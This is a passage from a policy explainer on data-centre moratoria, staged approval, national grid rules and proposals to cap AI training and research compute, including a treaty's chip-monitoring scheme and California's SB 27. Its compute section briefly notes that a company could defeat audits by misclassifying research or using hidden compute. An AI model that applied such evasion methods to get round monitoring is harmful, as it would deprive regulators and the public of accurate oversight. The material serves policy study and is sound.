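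Maine's legislators could probably have met the objection by exempting projects that had won a local vote, but this would have weakened the pause. New York's order has no such exemption. A town can still approve a large data centre, but its approval is not enough if the project also needs one of the frozen state permits.

### How a town or county pause works

A local pause usually starts when a council or county board passes an ordinance or local law at a public meeting. Planning staff then stop accepting or deciding applications for data centres. The freeze normally covers rezonings, special permits and site plans, and sometimes building permits. Developers who already hold permits can generally continue, although states differ on how far along a project must be to be exempt from new rules.

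Local governments normally set the length of a pause at the start. The Maryland county chose two years, and the town of Islip on Long Island has considered 18 months. During the pause, staff draft an amendment to the zoning code, which may not yet mention data centres. A typical amendment would say which districts can have them, how far they must be from homes, how loud they can be at the site boundary and when operators can test their generators. The pause ends when the council adopts the amendment or the time runs out, unless the council extends it.

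American courts generally accept such pauses if they are temporary and have a real planning purpose. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. But the majority suggested that freezes of more than a year may deserve special scepticism. A council that pauses for two years would be wise to record the planning work done in that time.

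A local pause applies only within the town's boundary and gives the town no control over the utility's prices. Texas counties mostly cannot impose one because they lack zoning powers. Developers who hear that a pause is coming also have a reason to file early.

Councils in England have no equivalent power. They normally have to decide a major planning application within 13 weeks, or 16 if it needs an environmental impact assessment, unless the applicant agrees to wait. If a council missed the deadline, the developer could appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, which would decide instead. A pause in England would therefore have to come from ministers or Parliament. National planning policy had a similar effect on onshore wind farms between 2015 and 2024, when its conditions were so demanding that developers built very few.

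### What to write during the pause

The AI Now Institute has published a menu of measures for states, arranged roughly from most to least powerful. A statewide or regional moratorium comes first, for much the same reasons as the national one that the institute recommends. The rest of the menu is in effect a list of rules to write in the meantime:

- **Disclosure.** States would ban non-disclosure agreements between developers and local governments. Developers could no longer use trade secrecy to withhold figures on energy, water, noise, jobs and tax breaks.
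- **State review.** Officials would examine every project of 20 MW or more, including those that generate their own power and never connect to the grid.
- **Subsidies.** States would end sales-tax exemptions and other tax breaks for data centres.
- **Electricity.** Data centres would pay the full cost of serving them, under a separate rate class. Utilities could cut their supply in an emergency.
- **Clean power.** Each site would have to obtain new, local renewable energy for every hour of the day.

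The disclosure rules would also require the names of all companies involved in a project, including end users. The public could then learn which AI company was using a site, but not what it trained there. The Energy Department's reports under the Sanders bill might not identify the company.

In one of the institute's examples, the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data-centre connections in central Ohio until July 2025, when state regulators approved special terms for them. New large data centres must now pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This pause dealt with a narrow problem that the regulator had the authority to settle. A state that wants new rules on water, tax, labour and noise all at once will probably find it harder to finish on time.

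### Bans, pauses, caps and voter approval

Campaigners and reporters often use "ban" and "moratorium" loosely, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to build.

| Measure | What it stops | How building can resume |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | All new data centres of a given kind | The council or voters repeal it |
| Pause | New permits | The period ends, or officials finish a set task |
| Capacity cap | Anything above a total for the area | Officials raise the cap, or an existing site closes |
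| Voter approval | Each project until residents have voted on it | Residents vote yes |

New York's 50 MW threshold determines which projects have to wait, but it doesn't limit how many 49 MW sites the state can have. A cap on the total would cover those sites too. A cap can also be set as a share of electricity sales. According to the AI Now Institute, Maine limits data centres to 25% of a provider's electricity sales in the state. This allows data centres to grow as long as other demand grows too.

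Voter approval might permit more building than any of the other options, or less, depending on the town. It would have answered Mills's objection, since a community that wanted a project could approve it. But a developer may spend years and a lot of money on a site before learning the result, and some would not take that risk.

Voters decided on several kinds of data-centre measures on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 across 10 states, and the news site Capital B reported that the only result in the industry's favour was in Harwood, North Dakota. In New York, where Hochul's decision was still pending, Gonzalez argued that the election results strengthened the case for more safeguards, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push* (2026).

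### Whether these are ordinary objections to nearby building

A sceptic could say that the votes reflect familiar objections to local development more than views about AI. People also object to warehouses, wind farms and blocks of flats near their homes, and data centres are large, noisy and employ few people once they open. The sceptic could add that the benefits of a data centre go mostly to people elsewhere. A chatbot works about as well from a thousand miles away, so a town's residents lose almost nothing as users by refusing a data centre, but if every town refused for that reason, there would be nowhere left to build.

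Supporters reply that electricity bills give people far beyond the neighbourhood a reason to object. The vote in New York's legislature gives this some support. Most members represent districts that are unlikely ever to host a 50 MW data centre, so wanting to keep one out of their own neighbourhood cannot explain their votes. Gonzalez, too, represents part of New York City, far from the upstate sites she has been touring.

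On noise and land, supporters would do better to accept that the complaints are local and argue that they still matter. A family that can hear cooling fans all night has a real complaint. The sceptic's point about everyone refusing is a good argument against permanent bans, but it is less persuasive against a one-year pause that ends with clear conditions, since those conditions may make a town more willing to accept the next project.

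The November results show that the opposition is broad. Opponents won 40 of 41 ballot measures in 10 states, too many to be explained by a few unusual towns or one badly run project. But the results are a poor guide to national opinion. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed something and opponents are already organised, while towns where residents are happy with their data centres have little reason to hold a vote.

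The results are even weaker evidence about attitudes to AI. The measures dealt with construction, and opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water and air pollution. A voter who uses a chatbot every day could support a ban because of the noise, while another could support it for fear of losing a job to AI, and the vote count would not distinguish them. Precinct results could help to separate motives. If voters mainly objected to living near the proposed site, support should fall sharply with distance from it, whereas support driven by worry about bills should be spread across the utility's service area. To measure worry about AI itself, pollsters would need to ask the same people about a data centre and about a factory with the same noise, water use and demand for power.

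## The case for growing in stages and at smaller sites

Staged growth lets data centres expand only as fast as the local grid, water supply and regulators can handle. A moratorium, by contrast, pauses construction and then, unless new rules follow, lets it resume at whatever speed developers choose. Ireland shows why staged growth appeals to regulators. According to the CRU, the country's energy regulator, data centres' share of national electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. A developer can finish a data centre in a year or two, while a new high-voltage line can take a decade, so homes and factories that come later may have to wait for power.

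Capacity caps, staged approval and decentralised expansion have different effects, though campaigners and officials often group them together. If a city caps new demand at 60 MW a year, one developer could take the whole allowance. Staged approval sets no final total, so a campus that passes every check can still grow very large. Decentralised expansion does not necessarily reduce total demand, because ten 50 MW sites need about as much from a country's power stations as one 500 MW site.

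A government can adopt any of these without the others. Dispersal alone wouldn't slow the growth of compute, except by making it more expensive, so anyone who wants slower growth also needs a cap.

### How staged approval works

A typical process would have four steps:

1. The developer applies for the whole campus. The regulator studies its effects at full size, but permits only the first block and publishes the tests for the rest.
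2. The developer builds and runs the first block. Meters record its power, water use and noise, preferably for a full year, to cover both the summer peak in cooling and the winter peak on the grid.
3. The regulator compares the measurements with the developer's forecasts and checks that any promised power lines or generators exist.
4. The regulator releases the next block, asks for changes or refuses. After a refusal, the first block keeps running.

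Building in stages is attractive mainly because it lets officials use measurements from the first block, not just the developer's estimates, when they decide on the second.

Take an invented campus of 300 MW, which the regulator releases in three blocks of 100 MW.

| Gate | Conditions for release |
|---|---|
| Block 1 | The grid operator confirms 100 MW of spare capacity at the winter peak, and the water company confirms that it can meet summer demand |
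| Block 2 | For a year, block 1 has stayed within its limits on power, water and night-time noise. New generation to match block 2 is running |
| Block 3 | Blocks 1 and 2 have both met their limits, a planned transmission line is in service, and the campus has cut its load by 30 MW within ten minutes in a test |

The developer has to decide how much to build before it knows whether blocks 2 and 3 will go ahead. Suppose building the substation, water main and other shared works for 300 MW at the start costs $240 million. Building them for 100 MW costs $120 million, and enlarging them later costs another $180 million. For simplicity, assume the regulator will allow both later blocks or neither.

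If *p* is the chance of approval, starting small costs an average of 120 + 180*p* million dollars. Building at full size costs $240 million with or without approval, so it is cheaper only if *p* is above two-thirds. At even odds, starting small is cheaper, with an expected cost of $210 million. If the developer knew the outcome in advance, it would spend $240 million with approval or $120 million without it, an average of $180 million. The uncertainty therefore costs $30 million, about 1% of the price of the campus if each block costs $1 billion.

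Delay would cost more. The developer might open a block every 12 months without gates, but every 27 months if each new block must wait for a year of measurement, a three-month review and then a year of construction. Block 2 would open 15 months late and block 3 would open 30 months late. If each block earns $4 million a month after all costs, the developer loses $180 million.

The regulator could let the developer build the next block during the measuring year and withhold only the power. The gap would shrink to 15 months and the loss to $36 million. But withholding approval would then leave a $1 billion building empty, so officials would find it much harder to refuse.

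The United States has had this problem with nuclear power. Its regulators traditionally licensed reactors in two steps, with a construction permit based on a preliminary design and an operating licence once the plant was nearly complete. At Shoreham on Long Island, a utility finished a reactor in the 1980s for more than $5 billion. The county refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never entered commercial service. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence, which settles questions about the site and design before construction and lists the tests that the finished plant has to pass. Regulators still do a second check, but mostly to confirm that the company built what it promised.

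A data-centre regulator could copy this by setting the tests each block must pass at the start. Staging is also easier for a data centre than for a reactor, because the first block earns money while the developer waits for the second.

Gates like these would protect the grid and the neighbours but would hardly restrict which models the owner could train. At the rates worked out earlier, the first block alone could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks.

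### Singapore's rounds of new capacity

Singapore has staged data-centre growth across a whole country rather than on a single campus. It stopped new data-centre construction in 2019, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*. It resumed with a competition, and on 14 July 2023 two government agencies announced that they would award about 80 MW to four operators, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023). Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme* lists the winners as Equinix, Microsoft, GDS and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance, chosen from more than 20 bids.

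The agencies hoped to allocate more within 12 to 18 months, but the second round opened on 1 December 2025, more than 28 months later. It offered at least 200 MW. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) set these conditions:

- A power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or better at full load. PUE is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so at 1.25 cooling and other overheads add a quarter.
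- At least half the power from approved green sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels on the building's walls.
- Platinum certification under Singapore's green standard for data centres.
- Wider benefits to the economy, such as research partnerships and training.

On 21 August 2026 the agencies provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, again from more than 20 proposals. All four promised to exceed the minimum sustainability requirements, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). This somewhat supports the idea of using construction as leverage, though the terms concerned only energy and investment.

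Singapore's agencies will review the need for another round in 18 to 24 months. They have not tied that review to results from the sites already approved, so there is no published test for moving from one stage to the next. The system isn't a strict cap, because companies with exceptional proposals can also apply through a separate scheme.

Singapore is putting all four of its new data-centre sites on Jurong Island rather than dispersing them. The government has reserved about 20 hectares there for a data-centre park that could eventually support 700 MW, according to eWeek's *Singapore’s AI Infrastructure Push*. Operators there can share energy storage and utilities.

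### Ireland's grid conditions

Ireland controls data-centre growth through grid connections rather than a national limit in megawatts. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2020) shows that by July 2020 the national grid operator was already making connection offers in two stages and reviewing spare capacity every year. On 23 November 2021 the CRU, the energy regulator, told grid operators to apply stricter criteria. These included whether the site was in a part of the grid short of capacity, according to a minister's answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024).

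The government insisted in the Oireachtas (2022) that the grid-connection rules "did not impose a moratorium", while the law firm William Fry judged the criteria so onerous that they amounted to one. The two descriptions are compatible because the rules allowed connections wherever the grid had capacity, but most developers wanted to be near Dublin, where it mostly had none to spare. Some took their projects abroad.

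The CRU replaced the criteria on 12 December 2025. A new data centre must now provide generation or storage, on site or close by, to match the most power it can draw from the grid. It must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand from additional Irish renewable projects, within six years of switching on. Very small sites, below 1 MVA, are exempt. (An MVA, or megavolt-ampere, is roughly a megawatt for a data centre.)

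Under Ireland's connection policy, a large data centre cannot increase its demand to the full contracted level until the matching generation is running (Arthur Cox, *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland*, 2025). If the generators later prove unreliable, the grid operator will reduce the site's permitted demand. The conditions therefore still apply after the data centre opens, unlike those in a one-off planning permission.

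EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) works out what the renewable rule means for a site that draws a constant 100 MW, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. Wind farms that produce 40% of their maximum output on average would need a capacity of 200 MW to supply 80% of that. Solar farms at 20% would need 400 MW. EirGrid calls both percentages very optimistic. If the grid could not take 7% of the solar output, 400 MW would cover only 74% of the site's demand, and the developer would need another 30 MW of solar.

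EirGrid ends an application if the project would overload any piece of grid equipment by more than 1 MW. It counts planned grid improvements only if they are due within three years, so a developer can't get approval based on a power line that may never be built.

Dublin fails these tests because the surge of current that flows during a fault is already close to or above what the circuit breakers there can safely interrupt, and the generators that the policy requires would increase it. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) therefore treats the whole region as fully constrained, even though the CRU wanted decisions made site by site rather than by region.

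Elsewhere, EirGrid thinks there could be room for 50 to 100 MW near each of Galway, Limerick and Cork, probably from the mid-2030s. That is 150 to 300 MW in total, while developers are interested in building another 6 GW. Even if the total were 300 MW, the hypothetical campus would use all of it, and none of the three areas could take more than the campus's first block. Ireland has no formal cap, but its grid conditions may have much the same effect for the next decade.

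However, data centres totalling about 2 GW already hold contracts, and many do not yet draw all the power they are entitled to. The CRU cites a forecast that data centres will use 31% of Ireland's electricity by 2034 on existing contracts alone.

### The Dutch size limit and Amsterdam's cap

The Dutch government has aimed its data-centre restrictions at very large sites. In February 2022 it halted them for nine months while it wrote new planning rules, but exempted Facebook's project in Zeewolde and two areas where Google and Microsoft were building (DutchNews, 2022). The permanent rule, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2023), took effect on 1 January 2024 and bars new "hyperscale" data centres everywhere except designated areas in the municipalities of Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon.

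A site counts as hyperscale only if its buildings cover more than 10 hectares and its grid connection is 70 MW or more. The government chose 70 MW because a site of about that size usually needs its own connection to the high-voltage grid. It chose 10 hectares because a single-storey data centre of that power covers roughly that much ground. But a multi-storey data centre can use far more than 70 MW and still cover less than 10 hectares. At the density Singapore plans for Jurong Island, 10 hectares would hold 350 MW.

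Developers have found the gap in the definition of a hyperscale data centre. In Amsterdam, the province granted environmental permits in July 2025 for a data centre of three towers, according to a minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Grinwis (2026), in *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s*, complained that companies were about to build data centres in Amsterdam and Lelystad that were hyperscale in practice but not under the official definition, and asked the government to tighten it. That would be too late for some sites, as Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands* reports that at least seven large ones already had permits and were under construction.

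In July 2019, Amsterdam paused new data centres for a year. In December 2020, it capped new connections at 67 MW a year, or 670 MVA by 2030. New sites had to be in one of four existing clusters, use water and energy efficiently, and make their waste heat available.

The cap was probably too loose to have much effect. Local grid company figures published by the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026) show that data centres' contracted power in the city rose from 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024. That is an average of about 6 MW a year, less than a tenth of what the cap allowed, although the figures may leave out sites connected directly to the national high-voltage grid. The national operator still declared the province's high-voltage network full in October 2023, and large users will generally have to wait until about 2032 for a new connection.

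In November 2023 Amsterdam froze new data-centre applications but allowed projects already in progress, up to a total of 350 MVA (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Under its new "no, unless" policy, the city refuses any new data centre or expansion above 2,000 square metres and 5 MVA, unless the developer had applied or begun formal talks by 28 December 2023 for a site in one of the four clusters. It can also make exceptions in Weesp, which merged with Amsterdam in 2022. An official notice of 18 June 2025, *Gewijzigde vaststelling paraplubestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), announced the zoning plan that gives the policy legal force.

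The city calculates that if it limits data centres, it might not have to build three substations. These would take up about 21,000 square metres that it would rather use for housing. Water was less of a problem, since data centres used only 1% to 1.5% of the local drinking-water supply.

Global Switch, one of the objectors, was in much the same position as the developer of the invented campus. It already had planning rights for a data centre of up to 72 MVA, which it was developing in phases, and it told Gemeente Amsterdam that the plan created legal uncertainty for existing sites. Amsterdam changed the rules when the grid ran out of capacity, and had never promised to release capacity in blocks with tests in between. Such a change is harder on a developer than a refusal under conditions it knew from the start.

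### Making developers justify expansion

Ireland and Amsterdam mostly ask whether the grid has room for a data centre. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, propose a much harder test, under which anyone who wants to expand data centres would have to prove that the expansion reduces total environmental burdens rather than moving them elsewhere or postponing them.

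Their argument rests on the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use more of it. Google reported more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than the year before. The paper concludes that efficiency figures cannot justify expansion by themselves. It proposes five questions to put to any claim that data centres are sustainable:

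- Does the claim concern the total, or only the amount per query or per site?
- Does it count chip manufacture, water, discarded equipment and local harm?
- Have companies used the savings to expand?
- Has the burden fallen, or has it moved to another place or time?
- What binding rule will keep the total down?

Gujral and colleagues would tie new approvals to additional renewable power and grid capacity, and to caps on total electricity use. When power or water is short, they would give scientific and public-interest computing priority over products designed to maximise user engagement.

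The Dutch state built in a way that might pass the test. It closed 64 small computer centres, moved their machines into four larger data centres and cut their electricity use from 235 to 128 GWh a year. Very few AI data centres could match that, because they add new computing instead of replacing old machines. Taken literally, the test would stop almost all expansion. The paper also allows for a milder version, which would keep new demand within local limits on energy, water and health. Ireland's rule is weaker than the literal test because it permits growth if new renewables cover most of it.

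Putting the burden of proof on developers makes practical sense because only they hold the figures a town would need to prove harm. Amsterdam's officials complain that companies treat much of the information about their data centres as a trade secret.

The proposal's weakness is that it considers mainly burdens. New hospitals and electric railways also increase electricity use, but governments approve them because the benefits are worth it. Gujral and colleagues do want society to decide which uses of AI deserve scarce power, but regulators have no established method for ranking a chatbot against a drug-discovery model. Refusals can also move burdens, because a data centre that one country turns away may end up on a dirtier grid elsewhere.

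The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* makes a narrower proposal for American federal land. Officials would presume that any data centre drawing on local water or power lines should be rejected unless it had state and local approval. A developer could meet that test without showing that total electricity use would fall.

### Ten small sites or one large one

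The usual argument against small sites is that they waste energy. The 64 centres that the Dutch state closed in its consolidation drew only about 0.4 MW each on average, so the consolidation is good evidence against sites that small, but weak evidence for choosing 500 MW sites over 50 MW ones.

The table roughly compares putting 500 MW of computers at one large site with spreading them over smaller ones. It uses a PUE of 1.15 for the single site, the midpoint of the 1.1 to 1.2 that Gujral and colleagues give for large data centres. For the smaller sites it uses 1.25, the highest that Singapore accepts from its 50 MW winners. Both layouts have 7 MW per hectare of buildings, as in the Dutch rule, and a 100-metre strip of open land around each square site. Each site has enough 3 MW backup generators for its full load, plus two spares.

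| | One site of 500 MW | Ten sites of 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Total power, including cooling | 575 MW | 625 MW |
| Land | About 110 hectares | About 220 hectares |
| Backup generators | 194 | 230 |
| Grid connections, at two per site | 2 | 20 |

The smaller sites need twice the land, almost entirely because of the open strips. They also draw 50 MW more, as much as the computers at one of the ten sites. At $80 per megawatt-hour, that adds about $35 million a year to the electricity bill, and the 36 extra generators would cost $72 million at $2 million each. These costs are small compared with that of the computers, which would probably be more than $10 billion in either case. Ten planning applications, ten construction crews and 20 grid connections may be a bigger deterrent, because any one of them can cause delay.

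Waste heat is easier to use from small sites. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, and pumping warm water over long distances is expensive. A 20 MW site gives off enough heat for about 15,000 homes, if each needs 12 megawatt-hours a year. A medium-sized town with a district heating network could use much of that in winter. A 500 MW site would need about 365,000 homes nearby to use its heat, and developers usually put sites of that size where few people live.

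Being closer to users helps much less, because distance hardly matters for chatbots. A data centre 500 km nearer saves about five milliseconds on a round trip. That saving matters more for financial trading and online games. It also matters more for the networks that exchange traffic in Amsterdam, which is one reason the city's data centres cluster together.

The best argument for small sites is that they may fit within the existing grid's spare capacity. In Ireland, EirGrid considers anything above 50 MW extremely large for the 110-kilovolt network that serves much of the country, so a bigger site needs a connection at a higher voltage. Spreading the load also reduces the risk of low voltage around a single huge site. But it doesn't remove the danger that many data centres will disconnect at once. EirGrid has recorded faults after which most data centres, including those far from the fault,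 switched to their own backup power and left the grid with a sudden surplus.

Spare grid capacity for smaller sites is also limited. Meeting all 6 GW of developers' interest in Ireland would take 120 sites of 50 MW each, but the capacity EirGrid has identified in the west would supply only three to six.

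## The case for limiting AI compute instead of buildings

Halting or capping data-centre construction would make AI scarcer for a hospital that wants help with its records, but a developer could still train a more capable model in a data centre it already owns. Some AI researchers and company employees therefore want to limit only the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so that capacity for users could keep growing.

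A limit on AI compute works only if someone outside the company can check what its chips are doing, so much of the detail in these proposals is about how to do that.

### From a pause to pacing

The pause letter of March 2023 set its limit relative to GPT-4 but did not say how to measure a system's capability. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay first posted that November, proposed a limit on computation instead. Countries would agree on the limit through a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could lower it as better algorithms got more out of each FLOP.

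In 2026, AI companies and their staff took up the idea of slowing AI development. In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause it, though a mathematician told Scientific American that he doubted the company meant it. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, which is less than the 2023 letter had demanded. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

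Pacing means controlling when developers reach a given level of capability, without stopping them for good. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares it to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic. Developers would speed up or slow down depending on how well security and public institutions could cope. He thinks a full pause would be a blunder, because the country that paused would later have to resume from a worse position.

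### A ceiling on training runs

The strictest of these proposals is much closer to a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to be disastrous unless researchers first learn to control it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

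These limits are low enough that the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Recent frontier runs use about a hundred times the permitted compute. Nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues prefer to err on the low side because they think a limit that is too high could lead to extinction.

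Governments would enforce the ceiling by controlling the chips:

1. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. Owners move them into monitored facilities. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else, which was about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025.
3. Officials track new chips from the factory. A few companies dominate the supply chain, which makes this easier.
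4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first they need continuing physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspections.

The 16-chip limit fits the thresholds fairly well. At a third of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about 11 days for a run of 10^22 FLOP and about three years for one of 10^24. Rules based on megawatts could not replace the chip limit, because a 20 MW site full of Blackwell chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day, and 16 H100s with their cooling draw less than 30 kilowatts, about as much as two dozen American homes.

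Users could keep running today's models on as many chips as companies chose to install in monitored sites. But they would not get more capable models, potentially for decades.

A ceiling on FLOP weakens as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. The treaty would therefore also ban some research into better algorithms, along with research that could undermine the monitoring. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to enforce, since people can devise better algorithms without a data centre. The alternative would be to keep lowering the ceiling, which would gradually restrict more ordinary research and business use.

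The United States and China would lead the treaty's executive council, and members would put pressure on other countries through export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous project themselves. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up some of AI's benefits and the United States' lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and make authoritarian abuse easier in some ways. They also accept that the political will does not exist yet.

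Whether those downsides are justified depends mostly on how hard it is to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues that careful developers can make the risks very small. People who agree with Amodei will see a ban lasting decades as a huge waste, while those who side with Scher and colleagues will think a modest slowdown only postpones the disaster.

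The November 2025 treaty proposal says the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, but warns that further advances could change that. A year later, AI already speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A ban on new training runs would leave the models that provide this help in use, so the treaty would depend more on the ban on research.

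### A cap on research compute

Another drawback of limiting only training runs is that researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait for permission to train. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a software overhang, a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump once training resumes. Other countries could also steal these improvements in the meantime. Lifland therefore prefers to limit the compute used for research, including experiments before the final run.

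Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop. Two of its members, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have worked out how companies could report their use of compute. The method has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, with the chip type, the hours used and who ran it. For most jobs the record also includes the model and data involved. If an AI agent starts a research job, the record links the two.
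2. **Classification.** Staff and AI classifiers decide which jobs helped to make AI more capable. A safety experiment that also improves capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company adds up the hours in H100-equivalents or a similar unit, and estimates how much of its compute stood idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and likely errors.
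4. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks the figures.

Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a longer version on a separate website, suggests that each report also describe about 30 projects that the company classified as not improving capabilities. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Outsiders could then judge whether the classification was fair.

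Once the shares are public, a government or the company itself can set a cap. Larsen and Dean give an invented example:

| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The missing one or two percentage points appear to be customer use that the company also trains on. When that use is included, capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%.

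If this company had the equivalent of a million H100s, capabilities research would drop from 640,000 chips to 190,000, while customers would get 510,000 instead of 190,000. No chip would have to be switched off, and nobody would have to stop building. The company would lose some of its future advantage over competitors, but it could earn money from the chips it moved if it found enough customers.

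But a percentage cap does not keep research compute down for long. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the industry's recent pace, 19% of the total would again exceed 640,000 chips after about 16 months. Research would still be slower than without the cap, but regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to stop research compute from growing. Larsen and Dean see their cap as a way to gain time, perhaps a year, for a stronger international deal.

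The cap could also encourage construction. At 20%, a company that wants one more chip for research has to find other uses for four more. People who support the Sanders bill because of electricity costs or water use would gain nothing from the cap and might be worse off. The chips would also stay in place, so if the government repealed the cap or failed to enforce it, a company could return them to research within days, far less time than it takes to build a data centre.

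Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. Staff could misclassify research, or the company could do some of it on compute that auditors never see. They think that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure.

Honest companies would also find it hard to classify their research, since much safety research makes models more useful. To avoid this problem, Lifland and colleagues suggested in the AI Futures Project's August proposal that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety work, and publish all the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions. Auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. Only 5% would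 remain for everything else, so this proposal is far stricter than the 19% example.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the first bill to put these ideas into law. President Trump has rejected a slowdown and Congress has not agreed on AI rules, so supporters have turned to California, where several leading developers are based. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, back the bill, called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

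Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out the bill's terms in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, but also criticise it in detail. The bill covers a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months. Both computing and staff pay count towards the $1 billion.

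From 1 April 2027, these companies could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents for research. From that date they would also have to wait for a set period before using a new model to develop others. The bill leaves the percentage and the waiting period blank.

The bill's effect will depend largely on the percentage chosen for the cap. For a company like the one in Larsen and Dean's example, a cap of 70% would not reduce research compute, a cap of 50% would cut it by about a fifth, and a cap of 15% would cut it by more than three-quarters.

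The companies would also publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how they divide their compute and how much AI speeds up their employees' work.

From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, thinks the office's powers could extend to absolute limits on how capable models may become. That is a lot of discretion for an office that mainly responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and it would need to hire people who understand AI research. But a fixed number in a statute would soon be out of date, so some official has to be able to change it.

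Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for smaller models. The limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but better methods may soon let companies do much of their research with models below that threshold. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or rewrite the exemption.

They also fear that the bill will come too late. One member of their group gives even odds that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by May 2027. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature's session begins in earnest on 4 January. Ordinary California laws take effect the January after they pass, so taking effect in April would require an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

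Enforcement would start slowly too. Independent checks of the compute figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit companies before then. Developers could choose how to measure their own compute. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, but the bill also leaves that share blank. The missing share matters because $1 million a day would be only about half a percent of revenue for a company earning $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

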